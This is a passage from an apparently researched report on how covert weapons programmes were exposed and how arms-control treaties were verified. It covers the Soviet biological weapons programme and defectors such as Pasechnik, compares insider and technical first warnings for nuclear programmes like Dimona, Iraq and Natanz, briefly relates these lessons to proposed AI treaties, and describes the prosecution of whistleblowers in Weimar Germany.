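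American intelligence analysts increasingly believed that the facility had released the anthrax by accident. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, he was not persuaded. He doubted the sources, mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, because the reports contained no evidence of the intestinal form of the disease.

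The Sverdlovsk outbreak was the closest this case came to citizen reporting. Doctors saw who fell ill, and some of their observations reached the West, but these second-hand accounts could not establish what had happened inside the compound. Meselson's caution was reasonable given such evidence, even though the accident was real. Moscow kept to its story until after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the Russian president admitted that weapons research had caused the outbreak, The Spectator (1993) reported.

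Leitenberg counts six or seven formal American protests under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente. According to the U.S. State Department's (2025) annual report on arms control compliance, the American government told Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. Soviet officials kept defending the meat story in Geneva and the United States until 1988.

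Kelly writes that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had an "impressive catalogue" of worrying information about the programme. Davis says his intelligence colleagues were by then firmly convinced that it existed, although many academics remained sceptical. The intelligence services lacked detail about the weapons themselves. A satellite could photograph a new institute outside Moscow, but Biopreparat's institutes had a civilian explanation for their buildings, and some of their work fitted it. Davis notes that moving the work away from recognisable military sites made it much harder to detect. It also allowed managers to tell any future inspector that the rooms of interest contained commercial secrets.

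### Pasechnik

Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Highly Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes. In October 1989, during a visit to France, he went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British officials flew him to England and began questioning him. He was the programme's first major defector, and he left some 16 years after Biopreparat was founded.

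Pasechnik's most important news was that at least a large part of the programme was strategic, meaning that the Soviet Union wanted weapons that could decide a whole war and attack an enemy's population at home. Davis remembers realising this when reading the first message about Pasechnik. Until then, British analysts had been debating whether any Soviet programme was strategic or only for the battlefield. Pasechnik also told them that the work had continued without interruption since the early 1970s, that it reached across the Soviet Union, and that Biopreparat's civilian appearance was a disguise.

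A defector has reason to exaggerate, since a more valuable source may get a better welcome. Specialists from several fields debriefed Pasechnik over months and could compare what he said with years of intelligence from other sources. Davis describes that earlier knowledge as the bones with "a little bit of flesh here and there", and Pasechnik's account was consistent with it. His account was also specific enough to check on the ground, because he could name institutes and explain what went on inside them. Officials later used this knowledge to choose which sites to visit.

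Pasechnik ran one institute in a network that kept its parts separate, so he must have known much more about some parts than others. Even so, as a senior manager he could explain first-hand what a laboratory was for, which no photograph of it could show.

Davis says that only Pasechnik's arrival allowed his staff to substantiate its claims. Kelly writes that the defection provided intelligence credible enough to get the attention of senior American and British policymakers. By both accounts, Pasechnik gave details to analysts who already believed in the programme and gave political leaders a reason to risk a quarrel with Moscow. The accusation itself was not new, since the State Department had made it publicly more than five years earlier.

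### Private protests

Pasechnik had no inspectorate to report to, so he told Britain's secret intelligence service, and the British shared his information with the Americans. Both governments kept it from the public. Hoffman writes that President George Bush did not raise the subject when he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in early December 1989.

Meanwhile, Katayev's papers show, Soviet officials realised that Pasechnik could reveal many of their secrets and prepared for questions. On 5 January 1990, the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. Five days later, Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about having no biological weapons.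 The next day, Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee officials, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had had no right to disclose anything about biological weapons to the draft's recipients, who were other Soviet officials.

On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. According to Leitenberg, they said they wanted to settle the matter without public discussion. The next day, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme. Hoffman describes the letter as very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another, and to Gorbachev. Leitenberg believes that Gorbachev was one of only four people who knew everything, so the two historians differ somewhat on how far his subordinates deceived him.

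Biopreparat helped to write the Soviet reply to the protest, and its deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, took the draft to Karpov. Leitenberg quotes their exchange, in which Karpov said that he knew what Alibekov did and that "none of what is written here is true". Both men knew that the document was false, and neither told anyone outside the system at the time. Alibekov himself defected two years later and became known as Ken Alibek.

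On 17 May the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a short paper about the programme as the two drove to Zagorsk with only their interpreters. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be so but would check. One of the Defence Ministry's biological institutes was in Zagorsk. Bush and Gorbachev discussed the issue at Camp David on 2 June. In late July, officials met in Zaikov's office to draft an answer, including the sentence "We have no biological weapons," for Shevardnadze's next meeting with Baker.

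Western leaders had decent reasons for secrecy. Gorbachev was withdrawing from Eastern Europe, negotiating deep cuts in other weapons and losing his authority at home, and they did not want to weaken him further. Davis says they later took the same care with Boris Yeltsin. Private pressure also achieved something, because Gorbachev agreed in 1990 to let American and British experts visit Biopreparat. Kelly thinks no such investigation would have been possible earlier.

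But the secrecy meant that the convention's members other than the three governments could not press Moscow over evidence they had not seen, and that Soviet scientists could not learn from the news that one of their colleagues had spoken out. *The Spectator* claimed in January 1993 to be the first British publication to print Pasechnik's name, more than three years after he defected. Two governments, rather than Rotblat's international authority, held Pasechnik's information and decided how hard to press Moscow.

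### The visits of January 1991

The visiting team first had to negotiate which sites to visit, how long to spend at each, how many people to bring, how to record evidence and exactly which areas it could enter. This took months and, as Kelly notes, gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up the buildings and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team spent two weeks at four institutes: Pasechnik's own in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and one near Novosibirsk. The American and British governments had chosen these four because Pasechnik knew them well and because both governments had recent, detailed information about each one.

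Davis was a member of the team. His hosts used up the limited time with speeches, insisted on taking any photographs themselves and allowed no video. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, they refused the team access to parts of the main research building. When Davis entered a dark steel test chamber and asked for light, they told him the bulb was missing or the switch had broken. A colleague passed him a pocket torch, but one of the hosts grabbed Davis's hand and held it until an interpreter persuaded the man to let go. Davis took deep dents in the chamber's inner door as evidence of explosive tests, but the hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it did not fit.

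The visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived, but they might have concluded less without Pasechnik's account. They saw test chambers, expensive safety equipment and a surprising number of guns for a medical institute, much of which a defensive programme would explain. Davis himself says that one can find a scientific excuse for almost any piece of such research, and that the visitors judged what they saw in the light of years of information about its purpose. The visits supported Pasechnik's account, but the visitors relied partly on that account to interpret the evidence. Together the two are therefore weaker evidence than two independent sources would be, though stronger than either alone.

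The buildings were clean partly because the mere expectation of foreign inspectors had led Soviet leaders, almost three years before Pasechnik defected, to plan the destruction of their biological weapons. Katayev's papers show that the Politburo was discussing these weapons in November 1986. Negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention had raised the prospect of inspections on Soviet territory, and the leadership set a timetable for destroying the stocks and the machines that filled the weapons. The military and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and advanced research never stopped. According to Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides, the destruction took place between 1989 and 1991. It also removed much of the evidence that inspectors might have found.

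### Yeltsin's admission and Alibek

In return, a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons sites shortly before Christmas 1991. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, they saw abandoned buildings and rusting machinery. Davis believes that some of the delegates accepted what they saw, while others persuaded the new leadership that the Americans could restart production within months. He calls that claim nonsense. The visits were meant to build trust, but they also gave the hardliners a new argument.

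Yeltsin led Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved that December. In early 1992 he told British leaders that he had discovered the programme was continuing, and he promised to close it, dismiss its chiefs and move the scientists to useful work. In April he publicly confirmed the programme's existence and decreed its end. Leitenberg writes that American pressure forced the public disclosure. None of the promised dismissals took place, and Yeltsin put one of the officials he had promised to dismiss, General Anatoly Kuntsevich, in charge of the commission that was supposed to oversee the change.

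Another employee of Pasechnik's former institute defected in 1992, and the British and American governments demanded a meeting in Moscow that September. The two governments and Russia signed a joint statement there, often called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and that "experimental" production lines had run until March 1992. It also promised access to the Defence Ministry's biological sites, which no foreigner had yet inspected.

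Alibek left Russia with his family that autumn. He had once run one of the largest production plants, and as Biopreparat's deputy director he had seen much more of the programme than Pasechnik. In *Biohazard*, his memoir of 17 years in the organisation, Alibek claims to have given American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of its activities. By then, however, Pasechnik had been talking for three years, foreign experts had visited four institutes, and Yeltsin had admitted the violation, so Alibek was adding detail about a programme that had already been exposed.

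Some of what Alibek later said in public is also in dispute. The clearest example is his account of biological warheads for the SS-18 intercontinental missile. Leitenberg replies that Soviet work on such a weapon began in the 1970s, stalled and was never completed. He adds that the claim does not appear in the records of Alibek's debriefings and that American intelligence agencies do not believe the weapon existed. Davis, however, treated such a missile as a real achievement when Frontline asked him about it. An outsider cannot easily choose between a historian with documents and an intelligence officer who had debriefed a defector. Still, a claim that a source first makes after becoming a public figure deserves more suspicion than one he made at the start. Doubts about this missile do not weaken the main finding, since the Russian government itself had admitted the violation.

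### Why the inspections collapsed

American and British teams made further visits between 1992 and 1994 that confirmed their suspicions, but they never gained access to the military sites. Russia blocked them with two demands, both based on the principle of reciprocity that the three governments had written into the agreement. Its negotiators first insisted on settling a long list of definitions and rules before any military site visit, arguing that the lack of such rules had led the earlier visitors to make false accusations. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad. Reciprocity thus let a government that had just admitted a violation hold up inspections by accusing the other side.

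Russian diplomats sometimes agreed to terms that military and arms industry officials then reversed. According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin had made it clear to President Bill Clinton by 1996 that he did not want to hear about the matter again. Leitenberg cannot decide whether Yeltsin had never been serious or did not control his own government, but it made no difference to the inspectors. Kelly calls the agreement a dramatic failure and concludes that traditional arms control works badly at dual-use sites.

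An insider's report is therefore only the first of several steps needed to enforce a treaty. In his story, Szilard considered what states should do once a report proves true, but the convention had no graduated penalties and no inspectorate to continue the investigation once the defectors had told all they knew. Members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In April 2002, the American government also declined to certify that Russia was complying with the convention, which delayed funding for reducing the danger from Russia's old weapons complex (Rissanen, 2002). Leitenberg concludes that without verification a state can successfully cheat on such a treaty for 18 years.

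### Where the matter stands

Russia has since withdrawn even its admission. In *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists quotes the official Russian position that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme. The convention still provides no way to test such a statement. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, published in 2026, says the lack of a verification mechanism is turning the treaty into a forum for political accusations. It cites a May 2026 claim by Russia's representative in Geneva that Germany was running a military biological programme in Ukraine.

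In its April 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department assessed that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating Articles I and II of the convention. It concluded that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and developed it further. It cites as one sign the continuing renovation of the Defence Ministry's institute at Sergiyev Posad, the town called Zagorsk when Baker and Shevardnadze visited in 1990. Renovation proves little about what happens inside, and the public report does not disclose the intelligence behind the finding, so readers outside government have to take much of it on trust, as they did in 1984.

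The two governments held no talks about the violation in 2024. The key military sites remain closed to outsiders, and Russia has made it a crime to disclose any information about the former Soviet programme. Rotblat had wanted national law to require people to report violations.

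## Did insiders or technical intelligence give the first warning of other covert weapons programmes?

Pasechnik told Western governments a great deal about a programme they already suspected. The first warning of most other covert programmes that later became public came from satellite images, suspicious purchases or careless talk. Insiders mattered more afterwards, when governments wanted to know what a site was for. But the public record probably understates what insiders contributed, because intelligence agencies hide their human sources.

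### What counts as a first warning

Popular accounts tend to credit whoever made the news, so this comparison defines the first warning as the earliest evidence that led an outside government or inspectorate to suspect the programme. Evidence that analysts received but dismissed therefore does not count. Confirmation is whatever settled the matter, such as an inspector's sample or a confession. The delay in the table runs from the start of the work to the first warning, and some of the dates are approximate.

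| Programme | Start | First warning | Confirmation | Insider's part | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Dimona reactor | Early 1958 | Tip from an American businessman, July 1960 | Visiting professor's report, late 1960 | None known in 1960 | About 2½ years |
| South Africa: test site | Mid-1970s | Soviet satellite, 1977 | President's admission, 1993 | None known | Up to 3 years |
| Soviet Union: Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1979 | American satellite, 1983 | Soviet admission, 1989 | None known | About 4 years |
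| Taiwan: plutonium work | Late 1960s | American and IAEA suspicions, by the mid-1970s | Chang Hsien-yi's evidence, 1988 | Revealed that the work had continued | Under 10 years |
| North Korea: plutonium | About 1980 | American satellites, early 1980s | IAEA samples, 1992 | None known | 1 to 3 years |
| Iraq: uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | Purchases abroad, late 1980s | Inspections, 1991 | A defector revealed one of the methods | Several years |
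| Iraq: biological weapons | 1985 | Western suspicions before the 1991 war | Purchase records and Iraqi admissions, 1995 | Hussein Kamel's departure led to a fuller admission | Up to 5 years |
| Iran: Natanz | 2000 | American images and purchasing data, about 2001 | IAEA inspections, 2003 | Unclear | 1 to 2 years |
| Libya: centrifuges | Mid-1990s | Intelligence on the Khan network, by 2000 | Seized cargo and Libya's announcement, 2003 | A member of the network reportedly helped the United States | About 5 years |
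| Syria: reactor | By 2002 | Israeli and American intelligence, by 2007 | IAEA finding, 2011 | Not public | Up to 5 years or more |

### Sites that a camera could find

*The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the earliest known American reference to Dimona, Israel's secret reactor in the Negev desert, to a conversation, although the site should have been easy to find from the air. In late July 1960 an Israeli oil executive mentioned the project to an American company official, who told diplomats in Tel Aviv that the site would be a power reactor. That September the American ambassador flew near it in a helicopter and asked what it was. His host, an Israeli Treasury official, improvised and said it was a textile plant.

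The best evidence came that autumn from Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan who was visiting Israel as a consultant to its atomic energy commission. His talks with Israeli scientists and officials convinced him that they had a large secret project besides the small research reactor they acknowledged. He also noticed that they had orders about what they could discuss. Although he was an outsider, Gomberg knew the field well enough to recognise what people were avoiding. Rotblat later hoped that scientists would notice similar signs in their colleagues.

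American intelligence had missed earlier chances to discover Dimona. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* reports that an official post-mortem found some agencies had held revealing information since April 1958. A report about the Negev site arrived in mid-1959, but analysts dismissed it because other statements in it were plainly untrue. The post-mortem does not mention photographs from U-2 spy planes, possibly because the government kept a more secret version. If those photographs aroused suspicion before July 1960, the table should credit aerial photography instead of the businessman with the first warning about Dimona.

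The reactor's discovery left its purpose uncertain. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a December 1960 report that correctly said Dimona was for weapons and would include a plant to extract plutonium. All the later American intelligence reports that Burr and Cohen know of treated the question of the plant as open until the late 1960s. Vanunu's photographs from inside the complex appeared only in 1986.

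In South Africa, a satellite provided the early warning that had been missing at Dimona. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) reports that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter in early August 1977 to say the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site there. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* adds that workers had drilled two shafts, each 750 feet deep, in the Kalahari Desert. The Americans apparently had similar pictures but had not told the British, who also learned of the site from Brezhnev.

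Governments could use this evidence quickly. *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* (Vance, 1977) set out the grounds for suspicion on 19 August, within about two weeks of Brezhnev's warning. After Pasechnik defected, the Americans and British took almost seven months to protest in Moscow. The two cases differ in many other ways, but governments using a photograph of a shaft at least have no informant to protect.

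The pictures showed much less about South Africa's plans. Eight months later, American intelligence analysts were "still far from certain" what the South Africans were up to, according to the memorandum *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*. President F. W. de Klerk acknowledged in 1993 that the country had built nuclear weapons and given them up.

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia caused a similar argument. A 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required each side to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, but this one was deep inland. An American satellite found it in 1983, and from then on the United States knew exactly where it was and roughly what it looked like. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then conceded the violation in 1989.

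North Korea is the best case for combining satellites with inspections. American satellites photographed the reactor at Yongbyon under construction in the early 1980s, but they could not measure how much plutonium the country had separated from the reactor's fuel. After North Korea accepted full inspections in 1992, IAEA inspectors found on their first visits that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. No known insider helped with either discovery.

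Syria hid a reactor from cameras more successfully by enclosing it in an ordinary-looking building. Israel bombed the site, at Dair Alzour, in 2007. The IAEA later concluded that the building had very likely housed an undeclared reactor, based partly on paperwork for Syria's purchases of barite, a mineral that can shield people from radiation. Syria bought large quantities of it between 2002 and 2006 and stopped the deliveries after the bombing. It said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents described it as material for filtering acid. The public record does not show what first drew attention to the site, so the case is not evidence for or against insiders giving the first warning.

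### Taiwan, Iraq and the Khan network

The United States had suspected since at least the mid-1970s that Taiwan wanted plutonium for weapons and had pressed it to stop. In January 1988, Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear energy research institute, left for the United States with evidence that the work had continued. American officials then made Taiwan close its largest research reactor and end the programme.

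The CIA had recruited Chang years before he left Taiwan in 1988, though histories often describe his defection as what exposed Taiwan's programme. The Americans acted when he left, but they must already have learned much of what he knew. Had he stayed, outsiders might still think that technical intelligence had uncovered the programme.

An Iraqi defector gave the first clear warning of one of the country's methods of enriching uranium, though not of its nuclear programme as a whole. Western officials knew by the late 1980s that Iraq was buying parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. They had largely overlooked a second method, electromagnetic separation, which American scientists had used in the 1940s and most experts considered obsolete. After the 1991 Gulf War the defector described this work, and inspectors then found the equipment.

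Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, used his suppliers to run a business selling the technology to other countries, including Libya. Scattered clues appeared in the 1990s. By April 2000 British intelligence knew that Khan's network was supplying enrichment equipment to at least one Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. British and American agencies then let the trade continue for more than three years to trace the other customers and suppliers. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy, and that December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes.

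Some of the information may have come from inside the network. In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis cites the journalist Ron Suskind's claim that American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network, in the 1990s and left him in place. If Suskind is right, the first warning about Libya may have come from an insider at a supplier rather than in Libya's own programme. Suppliers' staff can also report a secret programme, and they may live in countries where it is safer to talk.

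The case also shows a drawback of reporting to an intelligence service, which may wait before it acts. The agencies had good reasons to wait, since an early arrest would have warned Khan's other customers, but an informant who wanted the sales stopped at once would have been disappointed.

### Iraq's biological weapons

UN inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit that it had a biological weapons programme, mostly by tracing the programme's purchases, when Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. Kamel, the best-known Iraqi defector, was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run the industries that made Iraq's banned weapons. Many accounts nevertheless credit him with exposing the biological programme.

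Western governments suspected before the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had biological weapons, and they vaccinated many of their soldiers against anthrax. After the war the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had only ever had ten people doing defensive biological research.

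The inspectors found a way to test this story by accounting for Iraq's growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, but a factory making anthrax needs tonnes. In autumn 1994, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM tried to draw up a balance of the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired. In this method, inspectors add up what suppliers delivered, subtract what they can still find in storage and what hospitals could plausibly have used, and ask the government to explain the rest.

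According to the Middle East Policy Council, UNSCOM made its first breakthrough late that year, when it discovered that an Iraqi government import division had been buying the media. That December, the commission asked a few governments for records of sales to Iraq. The news agency JTA reports that Israel provided documents on the sale of ten tons. Intelligence services therefore gave the inspectors some help, but the useful evidence was sales records rather than an insider's account.

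In February 1995 the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says* described an assessment based on 33 tons of growth media. Iraqi officials claimed that the media and the documents about them had been lost in the uprisings after the war, excuses that UN officials called "lame". The estimate of Iraq's imports later rose. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts them at 42 tonnes before 1991, of which inspectors found 22 tonnes unused, leaving about 20 tonnes that Iraq had used, lost or hidden.

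On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting any agent into weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* credits the admission to the commission's investigations and "irrefutable evidence". Iraq also wanted the Security Council to lift economic sanctions, and its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered to discuss the biological programme if that looked likely. But Iraq would have had much less reason to bargain if UNSCOM had believed its story about the ten researchers.

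### What Hussein Kamel changed

Kamel's defection shows that a defector can prompt disclosures without saying anything. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) gives the dates. On 4 August 1995 Iraq gave UNSCOM what it called a full declaration, which again denied that it had made biological weapons. It also threatened to end all cooperation if the Security Council made no progress on sanctions by the end of the month. Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August. A week later Iraq withdrew the deadline. On 17 August it told UNSCOM to disregard the declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

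UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, did not interview Kamel until the evening of 22 August. By then Iraq had made its most important admission, apparently because it expected Kamel to reveal the truth anyway. The Iraqi government blamed Kamel for hiding the information and claimed that its senior leaders had known nothing. On 20 August Iraqi officials led inspectors to a farm that supposedly belonged to his family. The IAEA reported that the farm buildings held more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents and other material about Iraq's weapons.

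Kamel told the inspectors that the idea that he had hidden the documents on his farm was a joke. Somebody in the government may have moved them there to support that story. The boxes were still in Iraq after he left. The UN and IAEA accounts do not support the claim in *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*, by the American media watchdog FAIR, that he left with crates of secret documents.

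The interview notes, UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, show how much the inspectors already knew. Ekeus told Kamel that Iraq had put biological agents into bombs in December 1990, and Kamel agreed. Ekeus asked whether there had also been missile warheads, suggesting 25, and Kamel said yes. Such answers are weak evidence because the questions already contained most of the information. Kamel was more useful where he added details, such as his claim that an elite guard unit was hiding two missile launchers and computer disks with nuclear information in the same place.

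Kamel was also wrong or evasive on some points. He said Iraq had stopped work on VX, a powerful nerve agent, after the Iran–Iraq War ended in 1988. The UN report concludes that the work ran continuously from at least May 1985 until December 1990 and reached an industrial scale. Kamel may have forgotten, or he may have wanted to play down work he had been responsible for. Inspectors learned the truth by confronting Iraqi officials with the documents from the farm.

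According to the notes, Kamel said that "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said he had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed himself, and that blueprints and missile moulds remained. American officials who argued for the 2003 invasion of Iraq later cited his revelations as a reason not to trust Saddam Hussein, but usually left out his statement that the weapons were gone. FAIR drew attention to that statement and posted the transcript on its website. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles, so on this point Kamel appears to have been right.

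Inspectors in 1995 had good reason not to take his word for it. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret, without the supervision that the Security Council required, and had lied about the quantities. It claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991 but had destroyed only 83. It added the other six to help conceal that it was building its own engines. An insider can tell inspectors where to find a factory, but it is much harder for an insider to prove that no weapons are left.

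In 1999 UNSCOM divided its eight years of work into the periods before and after Kamel's departure. This is fair for the inspections as a whole, since his departure also led to disclosures about missiles and chemical weapons. But the biological programme would have been public without him. Inspectors might not have learned, at least for some time, that Iraq had put the agents into weapons. They suspected it and had urged Iraq in July to address the subject, but purchase records could not prove it.

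The inspectors also had powers that few treaties provide, because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions. In the six months to October 1995, UNSCOM's biological team made more than 150 visits to sites around the country, most of them without notice and over 20 of them to Al Hakam. The programme they were looking for could be very small. Iraq later said that in 1988 eight people with one 450-litre fermenter had produced botulinum toxin at a plant near Taji. Melman's argument that evasion needs a large workforce does not apply to a project of that size.

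### Natanz

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that opposes the Iranian government, made Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz public at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002. It named two secret sites, Natanz and Arak, and said that front companies were buying material and equipment for them. Many people have since treated the announcement as the discovery of Natanz.

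The American government almost certainly knew first. It reportedly briefed the IAEA on Iran's secret nuclear work nearly three months before the press conference (Gerami and Goldschmidt 2012, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*). Several member states had been warning the agency about possible undeclared activities since the early 1990s. In December 2002 the journalist Mark Hibbs reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on satellite images and information about purchases, and that the Americans had given the IAEA the exact coordinates of both sites in mid-2002. Construction probably began in 2000 (Carnegie Endowment 2003), so on Hibbs's account the analysts noticed it fairly quickly.

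The exiles also mistook the purpose of Natanz, which they said would make nuclear fuel. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* concluded from commercial satellite pictures and other sources that the site was probably a plant for enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, a technology that can also produce material for bombs.

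How the exile group learned of the site remains in dispute. Lewis thinks somebody leaked the American intelligence to the group, which garbled the details. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports that many people believe Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence. The group credits its own sources inside Iran, and John Negroponte, a former American intelligence chief, once made a remark that seemed to support that claim. Lewis (2007) answered him in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* with the same sequence of dates.

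The timing supports Lewis, since the press conference came only weeks after the briefing in Vienna. The mistake about the plant's purpose supports him less than it appears to, because a person who had seen American intelligence would probably have known that analysts suspected enrichment, while a builder or a supplier's clerk might have known only that the project was nuclear and secret. The group could also have had both a leak and its own sources. The public evidence doesn't establish whether an Iranian insider was involved.

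The announcement mattered even if the information was second-hand. The IAEA already had the coordinates and had assigned some of its staff to study commercial satellite images, but inspectors still needed Iran's permission to visit. Gerami and Goldschmidt credit the public revelations with starting one of the most intensive inspections in the agency's history. Publicity put pressure on Iran to open the sites, which private briefings had not done. The British and Americans had given up that kind of pressure when they kept Pasechnik's evidence private.

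American officials also had to decide how to accuse Iran without revealing their own sources. In *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran's Nuclear Program (Excerpts)*, from December 2002, the State Department's spokesman pointed to commercial satellite pictures, which anyone could check, of structures being built underground. If Tinner had told the Americans what Khan was selling to Iran, as Lewis suspects, the pictures let them accuse Iran without mentioning him.

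The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment, so photographs alone could not establish a violation either. The case against Iran depended on what it had failed to tell the IAEA. The agency's board did not find Iran in breach of its obligations until more than two years after the announcement.

### Does the pattern hold?

Outsiders can often detect large installations. Satellites gave the first known warning at the South African test site, Krasnoyarsk and Yongbyon, and they helped at Natanz. But somebody also has to look at the site and draw the right conclusion, as Dimona shows, and a determined government can make even a reactor look unremarkable from above, as Syria did.

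Purchase and shipping records can also expose dual-use laboratory work, so the other half of the pattern, that this takes an insider, is only partly true. In Iraq, purchase records exposed germ production before Kamel defected. Shipping documents helped in Syria, and purchases helped in Iran. Laboratories that look innocent still have to buy supplies, often from foreign companies that keep accounts. This method works less well if a country can make its own supplies. The Soviet Union could, and many outsiders doubted that it had a biological weapons programme until Pasechnik defected.

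Insiders were most useful for explaining what a project was for. Outsiders could see the South African shafts, the Krasnoyarsk radar and the building site at Dimona and still disagree about their purpose. People who had worked on a project could explain its purpose directly, in person or in documents they had written. Insiders were not the only source, though, since Gomberg worked out a good deal from a few guarded conversations.

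*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the fullest review of how well nuclear inspections have worked, covers three kinds of agreement: those that stop the spread of nuclear weapons, those that limit American and Russian arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. It finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each kind has had no known major failure. These systems have also had few attempted violations to catch, so the record is encouraging but limited.

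Baker describes how Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones, and the inspections did not reveal them. Baker knows of no state that tried to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from its declared sites. After Iraq's programme came to light, the IAEA negotiated stronger agreements that let inspectors visit almost any location, though many states have not adopted them.

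These stronger powers help only once inspectors know where to go. Baker argues that the IAEA depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious sites, and that it has no equally thorough process of its own. He mentions whistleblowers as another possible source of tips but says little about them. His proposals for AI focus on inspecting the specialised chips used to train large models. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, which makes them more like uranium than the weapons work Iraq concealed longest.

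Programmes that nobody discovered are missing from this record. Baker thinks there are probably few of them in the nuclear field, because a state that builds a bomb to deter enemies or win prestige eventually wants others to know about it. New governments also tend to reveal what old ones hid. This argument is reasonable for nuclear weapons, but biological weapons bring no prestige, and a state that has signed a ban on them has good reason to keep quiet. There may therefore be more undiscovered biological programmes than nuclear ones.

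Publicity also distorts the comparison. Exile groups and defectors often want credit for what they reveal, which can make human sources look more important than they were. Intelligence agencies have reason to hide their human sources, because naming one could get the person killed and discourage others. When a government attributes a discovery to satellites or "intelligence", an insider such as Chang or Tinner may have told it where to look. Some of the table's entries for insiders may therefore change as archives open.

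## What happened to the people who reported violations?

Most of the people in this history who exposed secret weapons work lost their jobs, their freedom or their country. Pasechnik resettled in England and Chang Hsien-yi in the United States, beyond the reach of the governments they had informed on. A German editor in 1929, an Israeli technician in 1986 and a Russian chemist in 1992 went to the press. Their governments prosecuted all three because they had revealed secret information that was true.

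### Weimar Germany

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to keep a military or naval air force after the First World War. On 12 March 1929 the weekly magazine *Die Weltbühne*, edited by the pacifist Carl von Ossietzky, published an article on German aviation by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer. BGH (1992), a decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, summarises the article as disclosing that a coastal branch of the airline Lufthansa was really a department of the navy, and that a "Department M" at a Berlin airfield did the same kind of work for the army. Each had 30 to 40 aircraft, some of which were at times abroad. According to the article, when a member of parliament named Krüger asked about the airfield, the defence ministry renamed the department and moved it to the other side of the airfield to avoid telling him that M stood for "military".

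In November 1931 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, sentenced Ossietzky and Kreiser to 18 months in prison under a 1914 espionage law. The formal offence was betraying military secrets, but lawyers called such cases treason by publication. An army expert confirmed under oath that both units were military units in disguise, so the article's accuracy helped to convict the two men.

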